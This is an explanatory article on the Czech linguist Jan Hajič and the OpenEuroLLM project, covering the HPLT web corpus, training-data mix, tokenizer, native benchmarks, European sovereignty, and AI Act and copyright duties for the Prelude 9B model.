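# Jan Hajič, OpenEuroLLM and the case for open European language models

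## Who Jan Hajič is and how OpenEuroLLM came about

Jan Hajič (born in Prague in 1960) is a Czech computational linguist who uses computers to study and process human language. He is a professor at Charles University in Prague and coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European organisations that the European Union co-funds. The partners are building language models for all the EU's official languages and several others. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write, translate and answer questions. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its partners have promised to publish the training data and code along with the models, unlike most developers of large models.

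Hajič has spent much of his career building language datasets and ways to share them. That helps explain why the project started with a very large text collection and comparatively little money.

### Treebanks, translation and shared infrastructure

Hajič started out in machine translation. According to Hajič's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he worked on translation between Czech and Russian at Prague's Research Institute of Mathematical Machines from 1984. He then spent 1991 to 1993 at an IBM research centre in New York state, on a project named Candide, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, co-funded. Most earlier translation programs applied rules that linguists had written by hand. The Candide researchers estimated probabilities from text that people had already translated. For a French sentence *f*, their program searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

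P(e) × P(f | e)

Here P(f | e) is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which the researchers estimated from pairs of translated sentences. P(e) is the probability of the English sentence on its own, which can be estimated from English text alone. P(e) is a language model, tiny by today's standards but with the same basic task as the models OpenEuroLLM trains.

Statistical methods need examples, and for grammar a treebank supplies them. A treebank is a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure of each one. Hajič's best-known work of this kind is the Prague Dependency Treebank, which he built with Eva Hajičová, Jarmila Panevová, Petr Sgall and others. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a US distributor of language data, published version 2.0 in 2006. In a dependency treebank the main verb stands at the top and every other word hangs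 from some word in the sentence, with a label for its role. Here is a made-up Czech sentence, *Malá dívka čte knihu* ("The little girl reads a book"), with simplified annotation:

| Word | Meaning | Hangs from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malá | little | dívka | attribute |
| dívka | girl | čte | subject |
| čte | reads | (top of the tree) | predicate |
| knihu | book | čte | object |

The noun endings show who reads and what she reads, so *Knihu čte malá dívka* has the same tree despite its different word order. English relies mostly on word order for this, so a parser (a program that works out sentence structure) designed for English does not transfer easily to Czech. In 1999 Hajič published a statistical parser for Czech with Michael Collins and two other colleagues. He also co-authored Universal Dependencies, which applies one annotation scheme to treebanks in many languages.

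Modern language models learn from plain text instead of hand-drawn trees. They use far more text than anyone could annotate, and much of the work is collecting, cleaning and sharing it. Hajič leads a Czech research infrastructure for this purpose, which joins 13 Czech institutes. *LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ* (Hajič, 2024) describes it as the national branch of three European networks, including CLARIN, the network for language resources. He also took part in the European Language Equality projects of 2021 to 2023, which worked towards digital language equality, meaning that every European language has the technological support it needs to thrive in the digital age.

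Hajič has been based throughout at the university's Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics, which has a staff of about 100, including some 30 doctoral students, according to Charles University. He was its director from 2003 to 2012 and says he has been vice-director since then. Charles University's directory entry, *prof. RNDr. Jan Hajič, Dr*, likewise lists him as deputy director.

### How developers train a model, and what they can publish

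Developers first cut text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model itself is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Czechia is Prague". The parameters start at random, so at first "Prague" gets roughly the same probability as any other token. The training program measures the error as

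loss = −log p(correct next token)

If a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives every token the same probability, its loss is about 12.5, using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.7 if the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives it a probability of one. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next stretch of text, through trillions of tokens. If all tokens count equally, a language that makes up a thousandth of the training text contributes about a thousandth of the total loss. Developers can sample that language more often, but repeating the same pages only helps up to a point.

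The result is a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To become an assistant such as ChatGPT, a base model needs further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The first official model in OpenEuroLLM's 2026 *Prelude 9B* announcement is a base model, and the project warns against using it as a chatbot without such training.

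Developers also differ in what they publish. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the training data are public. Users can run it on their own machines and train it further, but without the data they cannot check which texts it was trained on, or whether those texts included the questions from a given test. Developers of a fully open model also publish its training data, code, training records and evaluation results. The German technology outlet heise online, in *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse*, named published data as the feature that distinguishes the project from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

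### HPLT and the turn to data

OpenEuroLLM needed training data that it could publish, and it took much of it from High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), an EU project that Hajič coordinated from September 2022. HPLT had eight partners: Charles University, the universities of Edinburgh, Helsinki, Turku and Oslo, the Spanish company Prompsit, and the Czech and Norwegian computing operators CESNET and Sigma2. The project was planned for three years but ran slightly longer, and the University of Helsinki's *High Performance Language Technologies* page gives 31 January 2026 as its end date.

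The project was cheap by the standards of the field. Meyer (2025), in *AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*, put the budget at €6 million. The Finnish research portal Research.fi, in *High Performance Language Technologies*, lists an EU grant of €3.88 million. The grants to the seven partners other than Edinburgh add up to that full amount, so separate British funding may explain at least part of the difference.

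The partners originally expected to produce models. Sigma2 announced the project in *Now language models will be trained in European languages* (2022) on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and promised downloadable models with support for all official European languages. ChatGPT then changed what people expected of a language model, and according to Meyer the organisers turned to building a high-quality dataset that others could use to train models.

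The turn was less abrupt than this makes it sound. The EU had funded HPLT under a call for data-management technologies, and the paper *HPLT* (Aulamo, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) described both datasets and models as goals. The partners also kept training models. Hajič's slides *High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2024) list Finnish models of up to 13 billion parameters and Poro 34B, a model for Finnish and English, among the completed work. But a full family of large models was probably out of reach on this budget. Hajič estimated that cleaning the data alone would take 20 million hours of ordinary processor time, and that building large models would take millions of hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

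### From web crawl to corpus

HPLT's raw material was web crawls, bulk copies of pages that automatic programs collect by following links. Most came from the Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco, and the rest from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes crawls free of charge. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, set out how they made version 2 of the dataset:

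1. They gathered 4.5 petabytes of crawls (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), extracted the web pages, and dropped sites known to hold junk such as generated lists of phone numbers.
2. They removed pages whose code suggested machine translation, stripped out menus and other boilerplate, and ran a program that identified the language of each text. This left 62 terabytes, about 75 times less than the original crawls.
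3. They discarded documents whose language label had a probability below one half, and then near-duplicates within each crawl. The test for a near-duplicate was a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, meaning that the fragments two documents share make up at least 80% of all the distinct fragments in either. About 21 terabytes remained.
4. They removed pages that site owners had closed to crawlers, pages from a list of adult sites, documents under 500 characters, and documents with a low score on an automatic quality scale. The cleaned corpus came to 15 terabytes.

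Version 2 covers 193 language varieties, up from 75 in the previous release. It also includes 380 million sentence pairs that match English with 50 other languages, for training translation systems.

For version 3, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, started from 7.2 petabytes, with almost five times as much Common Crawl material. For every language except English, Russian and Chinese they now removed near-duplicates across all crawls together. On average, 73% of text segments in a language were unique, up from 52%. The headline sizes, 8 trillion tokens for version 2 and 30 trillion for version 3, exaggerate the growth, because the earlier figure counts words between spaces and the later one counts smaller units. Oepen and colleagues also recounted both versions with a single tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens):

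| Tokens | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9 trillion | 16 trillion |
| All other languages | 7.2 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Czech | 95 billion | 126 billion |
| Finnish | 53 billion | 73 billion |
| Basque | 2.0 billion | 3.2 billion |

By this count, the collection grew about 2.6 times. Most of the added text was English, whose share rose from 35% to 55%. Version 3 has about 127 times as much English as Czech and 5,000 times as much as Basque. More crawling helps the smaller languages but does not close their gap with English.

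Quality is uneven too. Speakers of 23 languages checked random samples, averaging 348 documents per language. Pornography was below 2% for most languages, and the language label was usually right, but an estimated 66 to 75% of documents in the Bosnian sample were in another language, mostly Serbian, which is very close to Bosnian. In up to 25 of the smaller datasets, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. The speakers also disagreed about what counts as natural text. One Czech annotator marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another only 1%, so the figures for that category are not very reliable.

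The HPLT team trained test models to check whether the text was good enough for training. They used the first releases to build small models that analyse text but do not write it, covering 75 languages. Hajič reported that these did better than mBERT and XLM-R, two widely used multilingual models, on the same tasks. Burchell and colleagues also describe the language and translation models they trained on version 2 as high-performing.

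The design for version 3 was more careful. For each of nine languages, Oepen and colleagues trained separate models of 2.15 billion parameters in which only the source of the text varied: HPLT 3.0, HPLT 2.0, or one of two rival collections, FineWeb and MADLAD-400. Each model got 100 billion tokens, so a collection's size gave it no advantage. The team tested the models after every billion tokens, using only those of 127 tasks on which scores rose steadily and depended little on the prompt's wording. They found that training on documents with higher quality scores can improve performance, which supports the filtering in the last cleaning step. These results are useful for choosing data but are weaker evidence about large models, which train on perhaps a hundred times as much text and mix many languages.

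### OpenEuroLLM's partners and plan

By early 2025, then, Hajič's group had a large public corpus and experience of running a European consortium, but no large model of its own covering all the EU's languages. OpenEuroLLM was to supply one. Charles University announced 20 partners. Eleven are universities or research and public organisations:

- Charles University
- the universities of Helsinki, Oslo, Turku and Tübingen
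- Eindhoven University of Technology
- the ELLIS Institute Tübingen
- Fraunhofer IAIS
- the research centre at Jülich
- AI Sweden
- ALT-EDIC, a body that several European states set up for language technology

Five of the partners are companies: AMD Silo AI in Finland, Aleph Alpha and ellamind in Germany, LightOn in France, and Prompsit. The remaining four are computing centres in Barcelona, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands that belong to the network of EuroHPC, the European joint undertaking that funds shared supercomputers. Meyer wrote that most participants had already worked on HPLT, but only five appear on both projects' partner lists.

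Hajič coordinates OpenEuroLLM, and AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The company was an independent Finnish laboratory until the US chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024. Its chief executive, Peter Sarlin, was co-lead at the launch, and OpenEuroLLM (2025) still named him in that role in May 2025. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) named only the company. The conference organiser DLD, on its page *Peter Sarlin*, still listed him as chief executive around the time of its 2026 event, so he may well have remained co-lead, but the project's report does not make this clear.

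The grant runs for 36 months, to the end of January 2028. OpenEuroLLM's schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, began with a catalogue of existing training data in July 2025. The first models, the texts used to train them and the evaluation code were due on 31 July 2026. The final dataset is due in July 2027, and the final models in January 2028, with reports on training and evaluation. Accounts differ on the number of languages. Meyer counted 32, made up of the EU's 24 official languages and those of eight candidate countries, while heise online gave 35, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

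OpenEuroLLM mainly makes base models, while a sister project, LLMs4EU, adapts models to particular uses. OpenAIRE's *LLMs4EU* page names ALT-EDIC, also a partner in OpenEuroLLM, as the coordinator of LLMs4EU. OpenAIRE's *LLMs4Europe Launches* (2025) listed more than 70 partners at the project's launch and five fields of application: energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science. A tourism company, for example, would take a base model and continue training it on a much smaller set of examples from its own trade. The division of work is not strict, since OpenEuroLLM has also promised an instruction-following version of Prelude.

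### What the project costs

Published budgets for OpenEuroLLM range from about €20 million to about €80 million, mostly because they cover different things. The best-supported total is €37.4 million, which heise online attributed to the European Commission. *OpenEuroLLM*, by the Commission's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, gives the EU's contribution as €20.65 million. This money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The partners and national governments must provide the remaining €16.75 million or so. In his *OpenEuroLLM* slides of June 2025, Hajič gave the co-funding rate as 25 or 50%. The EU's 55% share of the total fits those rates if most partners had to cover half of their costs and a few only a quarter.

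The €52 million figure comes from Sarlin, whom TNW quoted in *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025). He gave no breakdown. His figure is close to the €54 million that heise online found in the 2024 tender documents, so it may reflect what the organisers expected before the award. The lower total also fits later reporting better. Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, a report on the release of Prelude, put the budget at about 860 million Czech crowns, or roughly €35 million.

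The largest figure, about €80 million, is Hajič's total for OpenEuroLLM, LLMs4EU and ALT-EDIC4EU, a smaller project that coordinates the other two. DevelopmentAid (2025) lists LLMs4EU at €39.99 million. Adding OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million makes €77.4 million, which leaves a plausible €2 to 3 million for ALT-EDIC4EU.

None of these sums includes supercomputer time, which OpenEuroLLM applies for separately. It received 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo in Italy for May to November 2025 and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. In December 2025 it announced that it had then received more than 10 million across four EuroHPC machines (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Sarlin thought the computing might be worth more than the cash budget.

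## The case for open models in every European language

Hajič made most of his case in a short statement at OpenEuroLLM's launch meeting in March 2025. He argued in Charles University's *Budování velkého jazykového modelu AI odstartovalo na Univerzitě Karlově* (2025) that European companies need open access to good AI to compete on the world market, and that public institutions could use an open model to deliver services efficiently. He said the models would also preserve linguistic and cultural diversity and contribute to Europe's digital sovereignty, roughly its ability to build, inspect and control the digital technology it depends on. At the same event he told UK Forum, the university's magazine, that the main goal was a model that competes with existing ones and "will work very well for all European languages".

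These arguments are independent of each other, and they matter to different people. For example, a French bank that wants to run a model on its own machines has no particular stake in whether the model handles Maltese. A Maltese speaker who wants a model that does may not care who made the chips.

### Models that firms can run themselves

Edouard Geoffrois, the director of ALT-EDIC, made the commercial argument at the launch. He said that many small firms can't afford the big commercial models, or want to be sure that a model will stay available, and would rather run one locally than pay for a service. Once a firm has downloaded a model, the supplier can't raise the price, withdraw the version the firm has built on, or see the documents its staff enter.

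Prelude 9B is small enough to fit on one high-end graphics card, since its 9.095 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, would shrink it to about 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, small enough for many laptops. Hajič told TechCrunch in February 2025 that he wanted the model "as small but as high-quality as possible", in an interview that also appeared as Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap*.

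This is a good argument for open-weight models in general but a weaker one for making new models in Europe, because firms can already download Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma and run them in the same way. OpenEuroLLM has to offer something more. Hajič points to the law, since he expects full openness to help prove compliance with EU rules, and to language.

### Where the language argument comes from

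Hajič was working on the language problem long before ChatGPT. In 2012 he co-wrote the Czech volume of a series on Europe's languages in the digital age, according to European Language Grid's *National Competence Centre Czech Republic*. META-NET, the European research network that produced the series, judged at least 21 European languages to be in danger of "digital extinction". *Language Report Irish* explains the term as an eventual decline in a language's use because technology doesn't support it. Irish speakers regularly have to switch to English, according to the report, because tools such as virtual assistants and spellcheckers are lacking in Irish.

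The European Language Equality project took up the same question from 2021. Under its full definition of digital language equality, each language should have both the technology and the "situational context", such as funding and political will, that it needs to survive and flourish. Gaspari, Grützner-Zahn and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Language Equality*, stress that equality does not mean sameness, so a language with few speakers needn't have everything that English has.

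They measured progress with two scores. The technological score of a language X is a sum over every dataset and tool for X in a large European catalogue:

technological score(X) = score(resource 1) + score(resource 2) + … + score(resource N)

Each resource gets points for its features. In one example, a collection of financial texts in a single language, with three kinds of annotation and a licence for research use, gets 14.05 points, including 5 for the type of resource and 3.5 for the licence. A licence with no conditions would score 5, and one whose only condition is a ban on commercial use would score 1, so the metric favours the kind of openness Hajič wants.

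The contextual score estimates how good the conditions are for developing such technology. The final version uses 12 factors, among them the size of the economy, the number of Wikipedia articles and access to the internet. For each factor the researchers placed every language on a scale from 0 to 1:

factor score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They averaged the factor scores and then adjusted the result for the number of speakers, the language's legal status and its standing in Europe.

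In early 2023 English led the technological ranking, with German and Spanish at about half its score and French just behind them. Polish, Dutch and Swedish were in the top ten with about a sixth of the English score. Czech was outside the top ten, so its score was at most about a sixth of the English one. In the contextual ranking of the 89 languages the project studied, Czech came 13th, Irish 26th and Maltese 28th. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) concluded that all European languages are significantly or even massively under-resourced, apart from English and, to some extent, French, Spanish and German.

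The rankings are rough. The technological score ignores the size and quality of resources, so a treebank of 1,000 sentences can count for as much as one of 100,000. Gaspari and colleagues showed a draft of the contextual ranking to experts, who thought it placed Czech too low and Irish and Maltese too high. Ireland has a rich economy and a large technology sector, but both operate mostly in English. The researchers then added a penalty for national languages that compete with English.

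Czech is fairly well equipped with language technology. *Language Report Czech* (Hlaváčová, 2023) lists treebanks, lexicons, automatic translators and speech recognisers, and Hajič's own institute built some of the best known. General chatbots now do many jobs that once needed a separate tool for each language, so a count from 2023 probably overstates what Czech speakers lack today. The argument that speakers are poorly served is much stronger for Irish or Maltese, which are also the hardest languages to build a good model for.

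Hajič's university led the part of the project that looked ahead to 2030, and he co-wrote the project's overview article, *The European Language Equality Project* (Rehm, Gaspari and colleagues). He presented the vision in June 2022, almost half a year before ChatGPT came out. In the slides, *Language Technology Vision for 2030*, Hajič and Rehm (2022) treat very large language models as both a challenge and an opportunity for low-resource languages, those with little digital text. They call for commercially usable data in all official, regional and other languages of the EU, and for public funding. OpenEuroLLM follows much of this programme.

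### What 20% of the training data comes to

Prelude 9B is the first chance to compare the programme with a finished model. OpenEuroLLM trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 80% were English, mathematics and computer code. All the other languages shared the remaining 20%:

0.20 × 10 trillion = 2 trillion tokens

The number of languages is 35 in the announcement and 36 on the project's Prelude page. If English is one of the 35, the other 34 got just under 59 billion tokens each on average. OpenEuroLLM lists the token count for each language in its data repository, while the announcement gives only the 80% and the 20%. To show why the choice is hard, the table compares two simple ways of dividing the 2 trillion tokens with the amount of text in HPLT 3.0, one of Prelude's sources. The comparison is approximate because the counts come from different tokenizers.

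| | Czech | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Text in HPLT 3.0 | 126 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Equal shares for 34 languages | 59 billion | 59 billion |
| Shares in proportion to HPLT 3.0 | 19 billion | 0.5 billion |

With equal shares, the developers would use less than half of the Czech text and would have to repeat the Basque text about 18 times. With proportional shares, only one token in 20,000 would be Basque. The actual proportional shares would be somewhat higher, because HPLT 3.0 also covers many languages that Prelude does not. A sensible mix probably falls between the two.

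However, scarcity can't fully explain the 80%. HPLT 3.0 alone has 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English, more than six times what the run used, though some of these are in languages Prelude doesn't cover. The developers could have included much more German or Polish text.

There are reasons to include English text when training a model for other European languages. A multilingual model stores what it learns in one set of parameters, so some of what it learns from English is useful in other languages, an effect called transfer. A model trained on English text about how vaccines work, and on enough Czech to write Czech sentences, can often explain vaccines in Czech. Code and mathematics seem to help with step-by-step reasoning in any language. The best-filtered public datasets are also mostly English. Transfer helps less with word endings, idioms and local facts, such as which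 office in Brno issues a trade licence, because English text rarely contains them.

OpenEuroLLM trained a range of models with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens each, varying the proportions of languages in the training data to find out which mix worked best. The best mix depends on what one is trying to maximise. Maltese counts as much as German in an average over languages, but for almost nothing in an average over speakers.

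So the 80% doesn't refute Hajič's language argument. The fair test of digital language equality is how well the model works in each language, and equality never required equal amounts of text. But the project itself warns that Prelude performs best in high-resource languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) identifies the uneven supply of text as a principal cause of differences in performance between languages. Hajič expected this difficulty. He told TechCrunch that equality across languages was the goal, but he left open how far the project could reach it for languages with "scarce digital resources".

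### Synthetic text and a European tokenizer

One way around the shortage is to make more text. OpenEuroLLM worked with EuroLLM, a separate EU-funded project with a similar aim, on what it calls the first comprehensive multilingual synthetic dataset for pretraining, the main stage of training. Synthetic text is produced by a program. Prelude's data include a collection named MultiSynt/MT, where MT usually stands for machine translation. The idea is to machine-translate good pages from a language that has plenty of them and train on the result. This can give a language with 3 billion tokens of natural text many times that amount to train on.

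This decision is in some tension with the earlier work on HPLT, whose team removed web pages that looked machine-translated. The two are compatible because developers who make the translations themselves can choose the source texts and the translation program, and can label the output. Still, a translation program is usually weakest in the languages that most need translated text, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

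Hajič's argument about diversity covers both language and culture, but synthetic text such as translations may help linguistic diversity a lot and cultural diversity very little. A Maltese version of an American web page can teach a model Maltese vocabulary and grammar, but nothing about Malta. Cultural diversity probably requires libraries, newspapers and archives in the language itself. In his June 2025 slides, Hajič promised a search for more data in low-resource languages, with special attention to languages that are very similar to one another.

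The tokenizer also helps. OpenEuroLLM trained its own for European languages, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, most merges will form parts of English words. The Czech word *příležitost* ("opportunity") might then be split into six pieces, where a tokenizer trained on more Czech would need two.

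Splitting text into more tokens makes a model slower and more expensive to run. If a Czech text needs twice as many tokens as its English translation, the model takes twice as many steps to write it, and Prelude's maximum input of 256,000 tokens holds half as much text. A better tokenizer also fits more text into the 2 trillion tokens for other languages.

A large vocabulary has its own cost. The model stores a list of numbers for every token, once for reading and once for writing. If Prelude keeps the lists of 4,096 numbers found in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, whose design it closely follows, these tables take up

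256,000 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 2.1 billion parameters

or nearly a quarter of the model. OpenEuroLLM also offers a tokenizer half that size.

### Native benchmarks

A developer needs a good test in Maltese to show that a model works well in the language. Many multilingual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were translated from English, often by machine. Their questions may be about American law or school subjects, in sentences that no native speaker would write. Hajič told TechCrunch that he wanted "true benchmarks for these languages", and did not want the project to be swayed by tests that represent neither the language nor its culture.

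In his slides, he defines the aim more modestly, as benchmarks in "native form", meaning that people have translated or inspected them by hand, including their content. That rules out raw machine translation, but a careful translation of an American exam could still qualify unless the inspectors object to its subject matter. He also calls for checks that the test questions aren't in the training data, since a model could have memorised them.

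Hajič had already questioned benchmarks in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a position paper on natural language understanding (NLU) that he wrote with Simone Tedeschi, Johan Bos and others. Programs had by then beaten the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two popular English test collections, and some people concluded that machines now understood language better than humans do. Tedeschi and colleagues thought the comparison unfair. On many tasks, the human score came from a small sample of the questions, while the programs answered the full set. Some of the official answers were wrong, and the test makers often gave little information about the people who had set the human score. Programs could also exploit accidental patterns in the questions. These criticisms of the tests don't establish how capable today's much stronger models are.

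Native tests are especially important for a model trained partly on translations. Such a model might do well on translated questions because its training data contained the same odd phrasing and foreign subjects, and then do badly with real Maltese. Prelude's evaluation only partly meets Hajič's standard. It uses INCLUDE, which draws on local exams in their original languages, but also Belebele, a reading test that human translators translated from English. OpenEuroLLM reports in-depth evaluations for German, Norwegian and Finnish, none of which is among the least supported languages.

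### How European the model is

Hajič told TechCrunch that he hoped OpenEuroLLM would build the number one model. If the model turned out to be only good, he said, "we will still have a model with all the components based in Europe", which he would count as a positive result.

If "based in Europe" describes where the work took place, this is largely true of Prelude. It is not true of where the components came from:

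| | European | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the French company Bull supplied | Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors |
| Design | Training set-up | Qwen 3 architecture, by China's Alibaba |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary, which the project trained itself | SentencePiece software, by Google |
| Text | HPLT 3.0, MultiSynt | DCLM, Nemotron-CC and Olmo-mix, from the US |
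| People | Staff of 20 European partners | AMD, the US owner of co-lead AMD Silo AI |

Sedlák identifies the chips as Nvidia A100s, and the training run used 1,024 of them. Most of the raw material for HPLT's European text also came from an American organisation, the Internet Archive.

How much this matters depends on why Europe wants sovereignty. One aim is to keep using a model whatever foreign companies or governments decide. Prelude meets this aim because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and run it, and neither Nvidia nor AMD could withdraw it. But a downloaded copy of Qwen is almost as safe from withdrawal, so this aim only slightly favours a European model.

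Another aim is to know what is in the model, which depends much more on what is published than on where it comes from. Researchers can examine a public dataset from Seattle as easily as one from Prague, and the team used the published Qwen design with its own parameters. A European model with secret training data would meet this aim less well than Prelude does.

The foreign dependencies are most serious if the aim is to build the next model. Leonardo will keep running for some years, but Europe would have to buy its replacement's chips from American companies, and a US export restriction or a sharp price rise could stop larger training runs. Computing power is already the bottleneck, and in March 2026 Hajič named securing more of it for the final models as a significant remaining challenge. The web crawls are a milder problem because the project has its own copies, though these will become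 outdated. In his slides, Hajič mentions talks with OpenWebSearch, a European effort to index the web, which might eventually provide a substitute. If AMD withdrew its Finnish subsidiary, the project would lose experienced people but keep the published code.

Europe does gain a group of people who have built a large model, from processing raw web pages to releasing it. They could apply that experience to other chips and other designs, and they wouldn't get it from buying a licence or downloading someone else's model. This seems the most convincing form of the sovereignty argument, and it doesn't depend on every component being European.

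The idea of a fallback has support in Czech politics too. Czech Radio's *Česko chce AI Gigafactory, ve hře je i jazykový model* (2026) reports in its headline the view of the government's AI commissioner, Lukáš Kačena, that a language model needn't be top-class but should be "ours". This treats a European model as a kind of insurance, which is worth having only if firms and public offices could switch to it when they had to. Hajič set a higher standard at the launch, when he hoped for models that could compete with those available three years later.

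## Openness and compliance with EU law

Hajič expects compliance with EU law to attract companies to OpenEuroLLM's models. Speaking to Meyer in February 2025, he said of the EU's rules on AI, copyright and personal data, "We believe we can live with all of them." The next month he told UK Forum that complete openness, from the training data to the finished model, would let the project "prove that we meet all European regulations".

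He had already qualified this in the TechCrunch interview that Kowatek republished. He wanted everything to be open, but said that some of the data "cannot be redistributed" and that the project could store some of it for later inspection.

Openness and compliance can also conflict. Publishing data lets anyone search it for text that shouldn't be there, but copyright and privacy law limit what the project may publish.

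### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places four main duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its category for models that can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text:

| Duty | Applies to open-source models? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request | No |
| Give information to firms that build systems with the model | No |
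| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider may not make money from the model. Models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models, don't qualify. Prelude seems to meet all these conditions.

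None of the conditions for the exemption concerns training data, so a developer that publishes a model's parameters under the same Apache 2.0 licence but keeps the data secret can also qualify. Full openness therefore doesn't reduce OpenEuroLLM's duties further, although it makes it easier for others to check how the project has met them.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the four duties and the exemption in place. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is typically its coordinator, according to the law firm Freshfields, though it can be the consortium itself. OpenEuroLLM's coordinator is Charles University.

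### How much computing Prelude took

The duties apply only if Prelude counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a rough test, because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With the figures that OpenEuroLLM gave during training, this comes to

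6 × 9.095 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| One of the project's test models (2 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens) | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Commission's mark for a general-purpose model | 10^23 |
| Prelude 9B | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than 10^23 operations to train. It makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Training Prelude took more than five times that many operations, and its developers used a broad range of text, so the copyright policy and the data summary are almost certainly compulsory. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give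 an authoritative reading of the Act.

Prelude's training compute is also about 18 times below the 10^25 floating-point operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The next model OpenEuroLLM has announced, with 32 billion parameters, would need to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

Firms that adapt Prelude are unlikely to take on the duties of a model provider. In the Commission's view, a firm takes on those duties only if its further training uses more than a third of the original compute, which for Prelude means training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. A tourism company that trained it on another billion tokens would use one ten-thousandth of the original compute.

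### What the project published with Prelude

On 3 December 2026 OpenEuroLLM released the model together with copies saved during training, the code and settings, the training logs, the evaluation results and most of the training data. The release did not include the data for the annealing phase, the last part of training, in which the program makes smaller and smaller changes to the parameters. Under the plan OpenEuroLLM gave during training, this phase was to take up 20% of the run, or about 2 trillion tokens. Developers often save their best text for this phase, so the missing data may matter more than their share of the run suggests. The project says it is still packaging these data and will publish them soon, and it mentions no legal obstacle.

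Prelude seems to have the compulsory summary of its training data. The German site KIberblick reported on 4 December that the summary accompanies the model card, the page that describes the model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* requires all providers to use a standard form, which the Swiss National AI Institute (2026), for example, completed for its Apertus 1.5 models.

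A summary is much less useful for checking than the data themselves. A publisher can learn from a summary that a developer used a certain web crawl, but needs the data to find out whether its own articles were included. This is the best argument for Hajič's claim about proof. But published data can show a breach as well as compliance, and can't settle whether the law allowed the project to use a given text.

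The project hasn't yet given its full account of how it complied. OpenEuroLLM says the report with the details needed for regulatory compliance is due in January 2028.

### Copyright

Copyright is probably the hardest test of Hajič's claims, because web crawls consist largely of copyrighted pages. He told TechCrunch that under the European copyright directive "we can use anything we can get our hands on". The directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis:

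| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations and heritage institutions, for scientific research | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Can rights holders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can users keep the copies? | Yes, for research, including checking results | Only while the mining lasts |

Articles 3 and 4 both require lawful access to the text. Hajič's remark is a fair, if loose, description of Article 3, but under Article 4 developers must leave out works whose owners have opted out.

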